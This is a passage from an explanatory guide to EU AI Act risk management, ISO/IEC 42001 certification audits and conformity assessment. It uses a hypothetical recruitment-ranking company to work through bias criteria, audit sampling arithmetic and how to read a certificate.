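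Three annexes help with the AI-specific part of the work. Annex A lists objectives that an organisation might adopt, including fairness, safety, privacy and robustness, and less obvious ones such as AI expertise and maintainability. If the ranking company adopts fairness, what happens to the 100 people counts as an effect on one of its objectives, and the assessment has to address it. Annex B lists sources of risk, such as a complex environment, a high level of automation, poor transparency, immature technology and problems specific to machine learning. In the ranking company's case, the source is the training data, which consists of employers' past decisions.

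Annex C relates risk management to the stages of an AI system's life, from the first idea to retirement. Addressing a risk early costs less. At the beginning, the company could have asked whether a model should imitate past hiring decisions. Once 150 employers use the software, changing what the model imitates means rebuilding the product.

ISO/IEC 23894 contains no requirements, so no one can certify an organisation against it. A certificate that bears its number can only attest to something else, such as attendance at a course. As the JRC brief points out, a document containing only guidance also cannot give a presumption of conformity.

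ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) was still current in March 2026 and is due for review by early 2028 under ISO's five-year rule. It refers to the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 by date, so a newer ISO 31000 would not change the AI guidance until SC 42 updated that guidance.

### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up and document a risk management system and maintain it throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must also evaluate any further risks revealed by data collected after sale. Finally, it must adopt targeted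 measures against the risks it has identified.

The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design and development, or by giving adequate technical information. If a manager turns down disabled candidates at interview out of prejudice, the ranking company can do nothing about it in its software. The duty does cover the risk that a recruiter reads only the top 20 names, because the company could design the list differently.

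The order of measures is also fixed. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then add suitable safeguards against any that remain. It must also give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training. When choosing measures, it must consider how much knowledge and experience it can expect the system's users to have. Insurance is not one of these measures, because it does not protect the people at risk.

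After these measures, the provider must be able to judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The article does not define "acceptable", but it requires testing before the system goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has set in advance. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. A firm, such as a bank, that already runs risk management under another EU law may combine the two processes.

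### Assessing the fault under prEN 18228

prEN 18228 is meant to turn Article 9 of the AI Act into a procedure. It follows the product safety tradition and takes several terms from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, and from the ISO/IEC guides on writing safety standards. A provider works through preparation, analysis, evaluation, testing and control, then judges the remaining risk and monitors the product after sale.

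#### Criteria first

Clause 4 covers preparation. Management needs a policy for setting risk acceptability criteria, and the people doing the work need to be competent. The provider writes a risk management plan and collects the results in a risk management file. The provider also needs acceptability criteria for each residual risk and separate criteria for the overall residual risk.

For wrongful rejection, the ranking company could set this criterion before it runs any tests:

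> Among qualified applicants, the rate of wrongful rejection in a protected group may exceed the rate for other applicants by no more than one percentage point. No group's rate may exceed 12%.

The second sentence is there because a company can narrow the gap by treating other applicants worse. If the rate for other applicants rose from 10% to 14%, the gap would shrink to one point. No disabled applicant would benefit, and 4,000 more of every 100,000 other qualified applicants would lose out each year.

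The company needs a reason and evidence for choosing one point rather than three. An annex to the draft covers objective evidence for acceptability criteria. According to a note in the definitions, consultation helps in setting criteria. The definitions also include "proxies", such as advocacy groups and independent experts, who can represent the people affected. The company could therefore ask a disability organisation what gap its members would tolerate, and test what gap current methods can achieve.

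#### From hazard to harm

Under clause 6, the provider describes the system's intended purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the characteristics that could create risks. It then identifies hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to a hazard. In the example, the hazard is a model that has learned to give lower scores to CVs that mention a disability. The risk scenario begins when an employer receives 400 applications and its recruiter plans to read only the top 20. A qualified applicant whose CV mentions a disability is in a hazardous situation when she applies for this job. The harm occurs when she misses an interview because of the lower score.

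Breaking the problem into these steps helps because the company can intervene at more than one of them. It can retrain the model or change the list so that the recruiter sees more applications.

Estimating probability includes considering how many people are exposed and whether they can avoid or limit the harm. A job applicant can do very little because she doesn't see her score. She may also belong to what the draft calls a vulnerable group, which covers people with protected characteristics and people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood. The notes mention job loss as a temporary cause of vulnerability, so a provider of recruitment software should expect many applicants to be vulnerable.

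Clause 7 then requires the provider to evaluate the risk. The gap is five points and the criterion allows one, so the fault is unacceptable regardless of the expected cost of a lawsuit.

#### Testing

Clause 8 covers the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting of the tests. Small samples are a problem here. For a measured rate p in a sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

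±1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With a rate of 11% and a sample of 400 qualified disabled applicants, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so a measured gap of one point could easily be a real gap of three or four. Even with all 2,000 qualified applicants from a year, the margin is about 1.4 points. The company's criterion should therefore also state how certain the result has to be.

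A paired test is more precise. The company submits each CV twice, with and without the mention of a disability, and compares the scores to measure the direct effect of the mention. This test misses indirect effects, for example if the model gives lower scores for long gaps in employment and disabled applicants have more of these gaps. A company that wants to measure both kinds of effect needs both tests.

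#### Control and what remains

Clause 9 lists risk controls in order of priority, matching Article 9. The ranking company first tries to change the model. If that isn't enough, it adds a safeguard, such as showing the recruiter a random selection of lower-scoring applications. In its instructions, it also explains the limits of the scores. The company should not substitute a warning in the manual for retraining the model, even though a warning would be much cheaper.

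Suppose retraining brings the rate for disabled applicants down from 15% to 11%. The company would then meet its criterion:

Remaining difference = 2,000 × (0.11 − 0.10) = 20 people a year

Eighty more people a year would keep their chance of an interview, at an annual cost of €40,000, or €500 per person. The 20 who would still lose out are the residual risk, which the company can accept under its criterion. Article 9 still requires risks to be reduced by design as far as technically feasible. If an affordable change would close the gap completely, the company would have difficulty justifying a remaining gap of one point. The 20 may also have claims under equality law, regardless of the company's criterion.

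The provider also checks that its controls are complete and work, and assesses the risk that remains. Clause 10 then covers the overall residual risk, because risks that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together. The impact assessment in Section 2 found that the software gave lower scores to applicants who had taken career breaks. An applicant with a disability who has also taken a career break may lose points for both, and testing each effect separately would not show their combined effect on her ranking.

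Clause 11 covers the review of the risk management work. Clause 12 covers collecting, reviewing and acting on information before and after the product reaches the market. If a large customer introduces a new application form and the gap grows to three points, the company has to notice and return to the earlier steps. It will need data from employers, so its contracts with them should require them to send it.

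The differences between the two assessments come down to a few choices:

| | ISO/IEC 23894, looking only at the business | prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company counts | Its own expected loss | People who lose their chance of an interview |
| Size of the problem | €10,000 a year | 100 people a year |
| Criterion | Losses below €25,000 are minor | A gap of no more than one point, and no rate above 12% |
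| Result | Keep or insure the risk | Reduce the risk before release |
| After treatment | Still 100 people a year | 20 people a year |

A company using ISO/IEC 23894 could reach the right-hand result if it adopted fairness as an objective and set a suitable criterion. But the draft European standard does not allow the company to leave applicants out.

### Where risk matrices go wrong

Many organisations rate their risks in a matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and consequences along the other. The colour of each cell shows how urgent the risk is. A matrix is quick and easy to explain, and it can reveal disagreement within a group, but it's a poor basis for deciding whether to release a product.

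Much depends on what "likelihood" refers to. The fault in the ranking software could go in three different places:

| Event whose likelihood the company rates | Likelihood | Typical label |
|---|---|---|
| The software disadvantages qualified disabled applicants this year | Close to 100% | Almost certain |
| A particular one of these applicants loses out because of the gap | 5% | Unlikely |
| Rejected applicants bring a successful claim this year | 2% | Very unlikely |

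All three entries are correct, so a company that prefers a green cell can choose the third without lying. An auditor should therefore ask exactly which event each rating covers and who that event would harm.

Broad categories can also give very different risks the same rating. Suppose "unlikely" means 1% to 10% a year and "moderate" means a loss of €100,000 to €1 million. A 1% chance of losing €100,000 and a 10% chance of losing €1 million fall in the same cell, although the expected losses are €1,000 and €100,000. The ranking can even be backwards. A 9% chance of losing €900,000 is "unlikely", with an expected loss of €81,000. An 11% chance of losing €110,000 has an expected loss of only €12,100, but gets a higher rating because it falls into the next likelihood category.

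Some organisations number the likelihood and severity levels in a risk matrix from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A certain but trivial harm (5 × 1) then gets the same score as a very unlikely catastrophe (1 × 5). The numbers only rank the levels. Level 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as level 2, so the product has no clear meaning.

Dividing a risk up can also make it look smaller. If the ranking company keeps a separate entry for each employer, it will have 150 entries, each for less than one extra rejected person a year. Neither ISO/IEC 23894 nor the definitions in prEN 18228 require a matrix, so a company can instead write down the number of people affected, how likely the harm is and what happens to them.

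### Putting numbers on rights

Some numbers are unavoidable, because Article 9 requires probabilistic thresholds. An assessor can count people without putting a value on their rights, and the numbers are useful. Without the rates of 15% and 10%, the ranking company could say that it takes discrimination seriously and nobody could show otherwise.

Severity is harder to score. If the company scores discrimination as 4 and a breach of privacy as 3, its arithmetic implies that three cases of discrimination are exactly as bad as four breaches of privacy. It has no evidence for that and could hardly get any. A note to the draft's definition of severity says that the definition "does not imply numerical measure", so a provider can instead describe what happens to people, how long it lasts and whether anyone can remedy it.

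The law of fundamental rights also works differently from a risk calculation. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which no one may limit, from qualified rights, which allow interference under certain conditions. Courts judging interference with a qualified right typically ask whether it has a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and whether it is necessary and proportionate. A low probability of interference does not answer these questions. For example, an employer cannot defend discrimination against one applicant by pointing out that it treated 99 others fairly.

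Absolute rights create an even sharper conflict with the idea of an acceptable residual risk. Courts would not accept a permitted number of violations a year, even though providers cannot reduce the probability of every possible violation to zero. In practice, a provider can probably only set a criterion of no known violations, do everything feasible to prevent them, and stop the system if one is discovered. The draft's annex on fundamental rights has a section on acceptability criteria for interference with those rights, which suggests that ordinary product-safety criteria were considered inadequate.

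Under the draft's definitions, a provider can consider how people see the impact on their rights, but their views do not determine whether interference with those rights has occurred. A group may be unaware of discrimination against it, or may object to something lawful.

The ETUC newsletter describes a guide that could help providers make these judgements more carefully. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published it in December 2025. It recommends structured deliberation on severity and likelihood, involving fundamental rights experts and potentially affected people or their representatives. The guide is for fundamental rights impact assessments under Article 27, but a provider could use the same approach. Deliberation will not produce an objective number, but unlike a score of 4, it leaves a record of who made the judgement and on what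 grounds.

### Should the standard set acceptable levels?

prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria for accepting risks, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". This is probably the draft's most contestable feature, because it lets providers decide how much risk of harm from their own products is acceptable. ISO 14971 takes the same approach to medical devices.

One good reason for this is that, as with ISO/IEC 42001, no single limit could suit every product. A one-point gap between groups, for example, is meaningless for a system that controls part of the electricity supply. The JRC brief acknowledges that a general standard may not be able to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It says standards should contain clear requirements on processes and outcomes, and specify which criteria providers should apply. A fixed number would also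 become outdated, and companies might treat it as a target and stop improving once they reached it.

It is also doubtful whether a standards committee should decide how much discrimination society must accept, because this is a political and legal question. The committee's openness is already in dispute, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) confirms, which makes it an awkward body to set such a limit.

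Leaving the level of acceptable risk open still keeps this decision in private hands, because it falls to the company that sells the product, whose deliberations are less public than any committee's. The draft defines acceptable risk by reference to "the current values of society", but the provider has to work out what these values are, and it earns more if it decides that they allow more risk. As under ISO/IEC 42001, competitors can follow the standard while setting very different limits, in this case perhaps one percentage point and five percentage points.

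The comparison with medical devices is less reassuring than it looks, because the ranking company assesses itself. Under EU law, a notified body reviews most devices above the lowest risk class before they go on sale and can challenge the manufacturer's criteria. An authority may examine the ranking company's files later, but perhaps only after a complaint, and the people most likely to have grounds to complain do not know their scores.

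A general standard without levels is defensible, but it's a weak safeguard where nobody outside the company checks the criteria before release. More specific standards for areas such as recruitment could set minimum limits. It would be simpler for providers to publish their criteria and test results. Employers could then compare products, and disability organisations could object to a five-point limit before it caused harm.

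The draft provides for updating the criteria, which is sensible when methods improve or new evidence appears. But if the ranking company measured a gap of three points and raised its limit from one point to three the next day, it has not managed the risk. The risk management file should show when each criterion changed, who approved the change and why.

### Where the draft stands

The working group finished its draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. The enquiry began on 7 May 2026, but comment periods varied widely by country. The Lithuanian Standards Board's *AI risk management* (2026) gives 15 May to 14 July, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 September to 11 November for comments in Germany on the German and English version. DIN still listed the document as a draft in early November,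 and no result of the enquiry appears to have become public by early December.

A formal vote on the revised text normally follows the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional, temporary measure that lets the AI committee skip this vote if the enquiry succeeds. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version of the standard. Providers could get a text considerably sooner, but it might contain faults that national bodies had already pointed out.

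A negative enquiry result would not necessarily delay prEN 18228 for years. The quality management standard, EN 18286, failed its enquiry in January 2026 and attracted 1,288 comments, according to the ETUC newsletter. CEN and CENELEC still published it by July, and the Commission cited it in October. If prEN 18228 took the same nine months from the end of the German comment period, the Commission would cite it in August 2027, a little under four months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. iTeh Standards lists a planned publication date of 30 March 2027, after which the Commission would still have to assess the standard.

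The draft prEN 18228 also requires readers to use prEN 18229-1, an unfinished standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, so a delay to that standard could affect this one.

The ranking company should start assessing risk now. Article 9 will apply to its new model in spring 2028 whether or not the standard is ready, and finding out how many qualified applicants the software wrongly rejects will take months. The company can use the May draft as a working guide if it tracks changes and does not claim to conform to a European standard that does not yet exist.

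## Getting certified, and reading what a certificate covers

The ranking company has now set up its AI management system with the wide scope and assessed its risks. Some of its customers want an outsider to confirm this, so the company seeks certification to ISO/IEC 42001. Suppose it applies in January 2027.

Two standards set the rules for certification bodies. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify management systems of any kind, including those for quality, energy and information security. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifying AI management systems. India's accreditation board, NABCB (2026), requires certification bodies in this field to meet both. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for applicants, reproduces most of the clauses.

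### Choosing a certification body

Accreditation covers specific standards, so a certification firm accredited for ISO 9001 may not be accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. The company can check this in the accreditation body's directory. BSI is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by the American, British and Dutch accreditation bodies (BSI, 2026), and Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) reports accreditation from the Italian one. Schellman, the first firm with American accreditation for the standard, took eight months to get it, according to Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*.

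The company pays the certification body, which gives that body a reason to please it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore bars certification bodies from selling advice on management systems and from carrying out internal audits for the clients they certify. Someone who has advised a client normally has to wait two years before taking part in its certification. ISO/IEC 42006 also bars certification bodies from advising these clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out internal audits for them under another name, such as "inspection". If the ranking company has hired an outside firm for its internal audits, it needs a different firm for the certification.

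These rules don't remove the problem, since the company still chooses its auditors and can switch to others next time. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certification bodies to suggest that certification would be easier or cheaper with a particular consultant, so an offer like that is a bad sign.

### The auditors and the time they have

Under ISO/IEC 42006, an auditor needs at least four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of experience related to AI systems. The auditor must also have completed 24 hours of relevant training and have recent experience auditing management systems. The team as a whole must know the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, the technology it is auditing and the legal obligations that apply to AI. When there are signs of serious harm to people, the team must be able to trace those signs to the part of the management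 system that failed.

One year is not much for someone who has to judge whether a fairness test is sound. The certification body can add a technical expert to the team, but the expert may not act as an auditor. Until the end of 2027, team leaders can have even less experience of ISO/IEC 42001, because three information security audits can replace the three ISO/IEC 42001 audits otherwise required. The ranking company may ask about the auditors' backgrounds and object to a member of the team. It would be sensible to ask whether any of them has tested a machine-learning model for bias.

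The length of the audit depends mainly on how many people work with AI within the scope, and on the organisation's role. In Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, the audit firm attributes these figures to ISO/IEC 42006:

| People working with AI | Auditor days for an AI producer | Auditor days for an AI developer, provider or user | Auditor days for several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
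| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 11–15 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 66–85 | 11 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

An auditor day is one auditor's work for one day, so a team of two uses up two of them in a day. Part-time work counts in proportion. Suppose 30 people at the ranking company work on the software full time and 20 others spend half their time on it:

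Headcount = 30 + (20 × 0.5) = 40

The company designs, develops and sells its own software, so it is an AI producer in this table, and its audit takes 8.5 auditor days. If the certification body decided that the company had several roles, the audit would take 11.5 days. With the narrow scope from Section 2, only the eight people who work on the CV-reading component would count. The audit would then take 5 days and cost less, but the certificate would give readers less information.

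At eight hours a day, 8.5 days is 68 hours. Annex A has 38 controls, so the auditors would have less than two hours for each, even if they spent no time on clauses 4 to 10 or on writing their report. That is enough time to read the company's fairness tests and ask about them, but hardly enough to repeat them.

### The application

The company tells the certification body what scope it wants, where it operates, which processes it outsources and whether a consultant has helped it. NSAI, the Irish standards body, also reviews the complexity of an applicant's AI systems at this point. The certification body can turn an applicant down, for example if the body lacks auditors with the right skills.

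ISO/IEC 42006 gives auditors better grounds than ISO/IEC 42001 for challenging a narrow scope. It requires the certification body to ensure that the scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system". If the company replied that the CV-reading component was the AI system in question, the auditors could point to another rule, which requires the risk assessment to cover connections with services outside the scope. That would include the connection to the ranking model, since the component's only purpose is to supply that model with data.

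Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the company will withhold any information about the management system as confidential, such as source code or raw data. The audit can go ahead if the auditors decide they can do their work without that information, but the certificate won't show what was withheld. Otherwise, the audit has to wait until the company grants access.

### Stage 1 and stage 2

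The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the management system's documents and design and check whether the company is ready for stage 2. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, another certification body, describes a preparatory visit that usually lasts two days and includes a discussion of the business with top management.

The ranking company's stage 1 audit takes place in April 2027. The auditors read the statement of applicability, which excludes control A.9.3, on objectives for responsible use, on the grounds that the company doesn't use the software to hire its own staff. But the head of personnel mentions that she has been using it since February. The auditors note that the exclusion no longer holds and could count as a nonconformity in stage 2. The company has until stage 2 to set objectives for this use and update the statement.

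In June, the auditors carry out stage 2, checking whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch people work and look at records. They must also check whether the company has met its management system's objectives, so they ask for the results of the quarterly test that compares women's and men's scores.

The auditors also consider whether the management system can keep the company within the law, but according to a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

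### Nonconformities and the decision

Auditors must tie each nonconformity to a specific requirement and describe their evidence. They may not suggest the cause or a solution, because they would then be judging their own advice at the next visit. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise.

Suppose the auditors find two nonconformities. The company changed the ranking model in March without repeating its impact assessment, and it has no training record for one of its support staff. The missing assessment is a major nonconformity because the company could have harmed applicants without noticing, while the missing training record is a minor one.

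For the major nonconformity, the company has to do the impact assessment, find out why it was missed and prevent that from happening again. It discovers that its release checklist doesn't mention impact assessments, and adds them. The certification body must verify these changes before it grants a certificate. If it can't do this within six months of the last day of stage 2, it has to conduct stage 2 again. For the missing training record, the certification body only needs to accept the company's plan for fixing the problem.

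The people who decide whether to grant the certificate must not have taken part in the audit. Under ISO/IEC 42006, whoever reviews the audit report needs the same kind of technical knowledge as the auditors, but the person who then decides can know less. The company receives its certificate on 1 September 2027.

### The three-year cycle

A certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a recertification audit in the third:

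| Date | Step for the ranking company |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2027 | Decision to grant the certificate |
| By 1 September 2028 | First surveillance audit |
| During 2029 | Second surveillance audit |
| Summer 2030 | Recertification audit |
| 31 August 2030 | The certificate expires |

A surveillance audit need not cover the whole management system, but it always covers internal audits, the management review, complaints, changes, earlier nonconformities and how the company advertises its certificate. The recertification audit covers all the requirements again. If the certification body doesn't finish it in time, the certificate lapses. The body then has six months to complete the outstanding work, after which it must repeat at least stage 2.

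Between visits, the company must tell the certification body about anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists examples, including new owners, new sites and major changes to processes, but it doesn't list a new AI model. The ranking company plans to release its new model in spring 2028, and it might not tell the certification body if it sees no effect on the management system. Employers could then use the new model for several months before an auditor asked about it.

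The certification body can make short-notice visits to investigate complaints. It must suspend the certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements or refuses surveillance audits. A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid, but a copy on the company's website will look the same as before.

### What a sample can miss

Auditors can't look at everything. ISO/IEC 17021-1 calls for "appropriate sampling" and requires auditors to tell the client that sampling makes their conclusions uncertain. NABCB's checklist sets no minimum number of AI systems that auditors must examine.

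Imagine a larger company with 40 AI systems, four of which have a serious defect. An auditor picks five at random. The first is sound with a probability of 36 in 40. If it is, 35 of the remaining 39 are sound, and so on for the other picks. The chance that the auditor sees none of the four defective systems is therefore

36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36 ≈ 0.57

or about 57%. A larger sample helps, but more slowly than one might hope:

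| Systems examined, out of 40 | Chance of seeing none of the four defective ones |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 15 | 14% |
| 21 | 4% |

The auditor would have to examine more than half of the systems to bring the chance of missing the defects below 5%. If the auditor examines five systems in the initial audit and five different ones in each of two surveillance audits, 15 in total, there is still a 14% chance that the defects go unseen for almost the whole cycle.

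The calculation assumes that an auditor who examines a defective system always recognises the defect. If the auditor recognises it only half the time, the chance of missing all four defective systems in a sample of five rises from 57% to 77%. But good auditors don't pick at random. ISO/IEC 42006 calls for a selection based on risk, and an auditor who starts with the systems that affect people's jobs or health will probably do better than these figures, while one who accepts the five systems the client suggests may do much worse.

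The ranking company has only one AI system, but the same arithmetic applies to its records. If it released 40 updates since the last audit and skipped the fairness test for four of them, an auditor who asks for the test reports for five randomly chosen updates has a 57% chance of finding nothing wrong.

### Reading a certificate

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certificate must identify the client, its location, the standard, the scope, the certification body and the relevant dates. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires a signature, the version of the statement of applicability and a notice that the certificate does not authorise labelling products. Three published examples show how much certificates can differ: A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the American software company Automation Anywhere, LL-C's certificate (2026) for Auditdata in Denmark and Applus's certificate (2026) for Qualifyze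 in Spain.

| | Automation Anywhere | Auditdata | Qualifyze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by | A-LIGN | LL-C | Applus |
| Scope | All AI-based automation products and services for customers | Use of AI in software development, consulting and internal processes | An "Information Security Management System" that supports audit management services |
| Sites | San Jose | Copenhagen | Barcelona and Frankfurt |
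| Statement of applicability | Version 1.2, 4 June 2025 | Version 02, 12 March 2026 | Version 1, no date |
| Valid until | 21 October 2028 | 8 April 2029 | 6 August 2029 |

A reader should first check who issued the certificate and look for an accreditation body's mark. The mark is easy to copy, so it's worth also checking the directory. Some certificates still carry the mark of IAF, which Global ACI has replaced. According to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations*, existing marks remain valid during the transition.

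The scope deserves the most attention. Automation Anywhere's is broad and informative. It covers the company's own models and those it obtains from others, such as OpenAI's through Microsoft, and it names the departments involved. The certificate lists the company's roles as AI provider and AI user. A customer might ask why it doesn't also list AI producer, since the company builds models itself.

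Auditdata's certificate concerns the company's use of AI in its own work. A customer would not find a clear answer there about how the company manages AI features in the products it sells. If the ranking company's certificate had this wording, it could cover programmers' use of a coding assistant but not the ranking model.

The scope on the Qualifyze certificate wrongly names an information security management system, which is the subject of ISO/IEC 27001, and doesn't mention AI. Someone may have copied the text from another certificate. But ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires that the scope not be misleading or ambiguous, and a customer can't tell from this one which AI systems the auditors considered.

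A certificate lists the sites it covers, which matters if the relevant work happens elsewhere. It also identifies the version of the statement of applicability, so a customer can ask for that document and see which controls the company left out. The dates show whether the certificate has expired. LL-C's certificate also gives the date of the last on-site audit and the deadline for the first surveillance audit, so in May 2027 a customer could ask whether the surveillance audit had taken place. Certification bodies must confirm a certificate's status and scope on request, so asking them is the simplest way to find out about a suspension. They keep the audit report confidential, but a customer can ask the certified company for it.

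Announcements often contain much less than certificates. In January 2025, Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had achieved certification. It named Schellman as the certification body and ANAB, the American accreditation body, as Schellman's accreditor, so anyone can check both. The announcement omits the scope, sites, version of the statement of applicability and expiry date, and refers readers to the certificate on the company's Trust Center. Anthropic also lists the certification in a support article about its commercial products, and deals with consumer products separately. The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) doesn't give a scope either. Someone who wants to know whether the management system covers the training of new models, or only the services that Anthropic sells to businesses, has to read the certificate.

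AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* says the certificate held by Amazon's cloud division applies to a specified list of services. AWS named four of them when it announced the certification in November 2024: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. It passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. The FAQs add that using AWS does not make a customer certified, so the ranking company can't claim Amazon's certificate as its own if it runs its model on Amazon's servers.

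### Why the product is not certified

In September 2026, CMiC (2026), a Canadian maker of software for construction firms, announced its certification to ISO/IEC 42001. CMiC correctly says at the start of its press release that the certificate is for its AI management system, which covers AL, a chatbot within its NEXUS platform. Further down, it calls the chatbot itself "CMiC's certified AI chatbot". The headline connects the certification with the whole platform, which also has AI agents that match purchase orders and assign costs, but the scope CMiC describes doesn't include those agents.

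ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids this kind of wording. It requires certification bodies to prohibit clients by contract from suggesting that the body has certified a product, and to act if they do. Schellman, which certified CMiC, almost certainly knew about the release, because one of its managers praises the client in it. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* similarly describes Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as "certified as ISO/IEC 42001:2023 compliant".

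The auditors did different work from what the wording suggests. To certify a product, an assessor needs requirements for the product itself, such as a maximum difference between two groups' error rates, and evidence that a particular version meets them. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no such requirements. Certification bodies for products follow another standard, ISO/IEC 17065, which ISO (2025) refers to for certifying AI products.

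Suppose the ranking company had set its own limit of six points for the gap in wrongful rejections described in Section 3. The measured gap of five points would be within that limit, an auditor could find that the company had followed every step correctly, and the company could keep its certificate even though its software still disadvantaged disabled applicants.

The company could describe its certificate accurately in two sentences:

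> [Name of certification body] has certified our AI management system to ISO/IEC 42001:2023. The certificate covers how we design, train, test, sell, support and monitor our applicant-ranking software, but it does not certify the software itself.

An "ISO 42001 certified" badge next to the applicants' scores would be misleading, because a recruiter would probably think the certification applies to the scores.

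### How many certificates exist

There seems to be no official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of ISO's yearly survey, lists 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001. It covers 16 standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001. In April 2026, BSI (2026) wrote that "only a small number of organizations" had obtained certification to the standard, but it was congratulating a client and so had a reason to stress how rare certification was. A count of certificates would not show how many applicants had failed, and certification bodies don't have to publish that number.

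## Choosing the conformity assessment procedure the AI Act requires

The ranking company has had its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since September 2027. Before it can sell its new model in spring 2028, it also has to complete a conformity assessment under the AI Act. Under Article 43, the procedure a provider must follow depends on what the AI system is for, whether it is part of a regulated product and, in some cases, which standards the provider has applied.

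The Digital Omnibus rewrote the rules for regulated products in July 2026 and left the rest of the scheme as it was:

| AI system | Procedure | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), where the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Internal control or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
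| Other biometric systems | Annex VII | A notified body, or the market surveillance authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions |
| AI in a product listed in Section A of Annex I, such as a toy, lift or medical device | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added | A notified body, or the manufacturer if the product's law allows it and the standards cover everything |

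The product's procedure applies to a system that falls under both annexes, such as a medical device that infers emotions from a patient's voice.

### Internal control step by step

According to the Act's recitals, professional certifiers had experience mainly with product safety, and many AI systems pose risks of a different kind. The legislators therefore limited outside assessment, at least at first. The Commission can later require notified bodies to assess other Annex III systems, but it must consider whether there are enough of these bodies.

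Annex VI describes internal control in a few lines. The provider makes three checks, and other articles add what follows:

| Provision | What the ranking company does |
|---|---|
| Annex VI, point 2 | Verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 |
| Annex VI, point 3 | Examines the technical documentation to judge whether the new model meets Articles 9 to 15 |
| Annex VI, point 4 | Verifies that its development work and its plan for monitoring after sale match the documentation |
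| Article 47 | Signs an EU declaration of conformity |
| Article 48 | Adds the CE marking, in digital form if it supplies the software online |
| Article 49 | Registers itself and the software in an EU database |

The technical documentation describes the system's purpose, design, training data, test results, human oversight, risk management and monitoring plan. A company of 80 people can normally use a simplified form, which the Commission must provide for smaller firms. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

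Comparing the documentation with the development work can reveal errors that reading the documentation alone would not. Suppose the documentation includes a bias test of version 4.1, but the company has since changed the CV-reading component and plans to release version 4.2. The company then has to repeat the test, because customers won't use the version it tested.

In the declaration, the company takes sole responsibility for the software's compliance. The declaration identifies the software and any harmonised standards used, and a named person signs it. The company must keep the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years. It doesn't submit the documentation to an authority for approval, although an authority can ask for it later.

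Annex VI does not require the people who do the checks to be independent of those who built the model. ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter because it requires internal audits to be objective and impartial. The ranking company could have its internal auditors do the Annex VI checks too.

A provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the ranking company wants to retrain its model every quarter, it should describe in the documentation what will change and within what limits. Selling the software for promotion decisions would alter its purpose and require a new assessment.

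### Working without a cited standard

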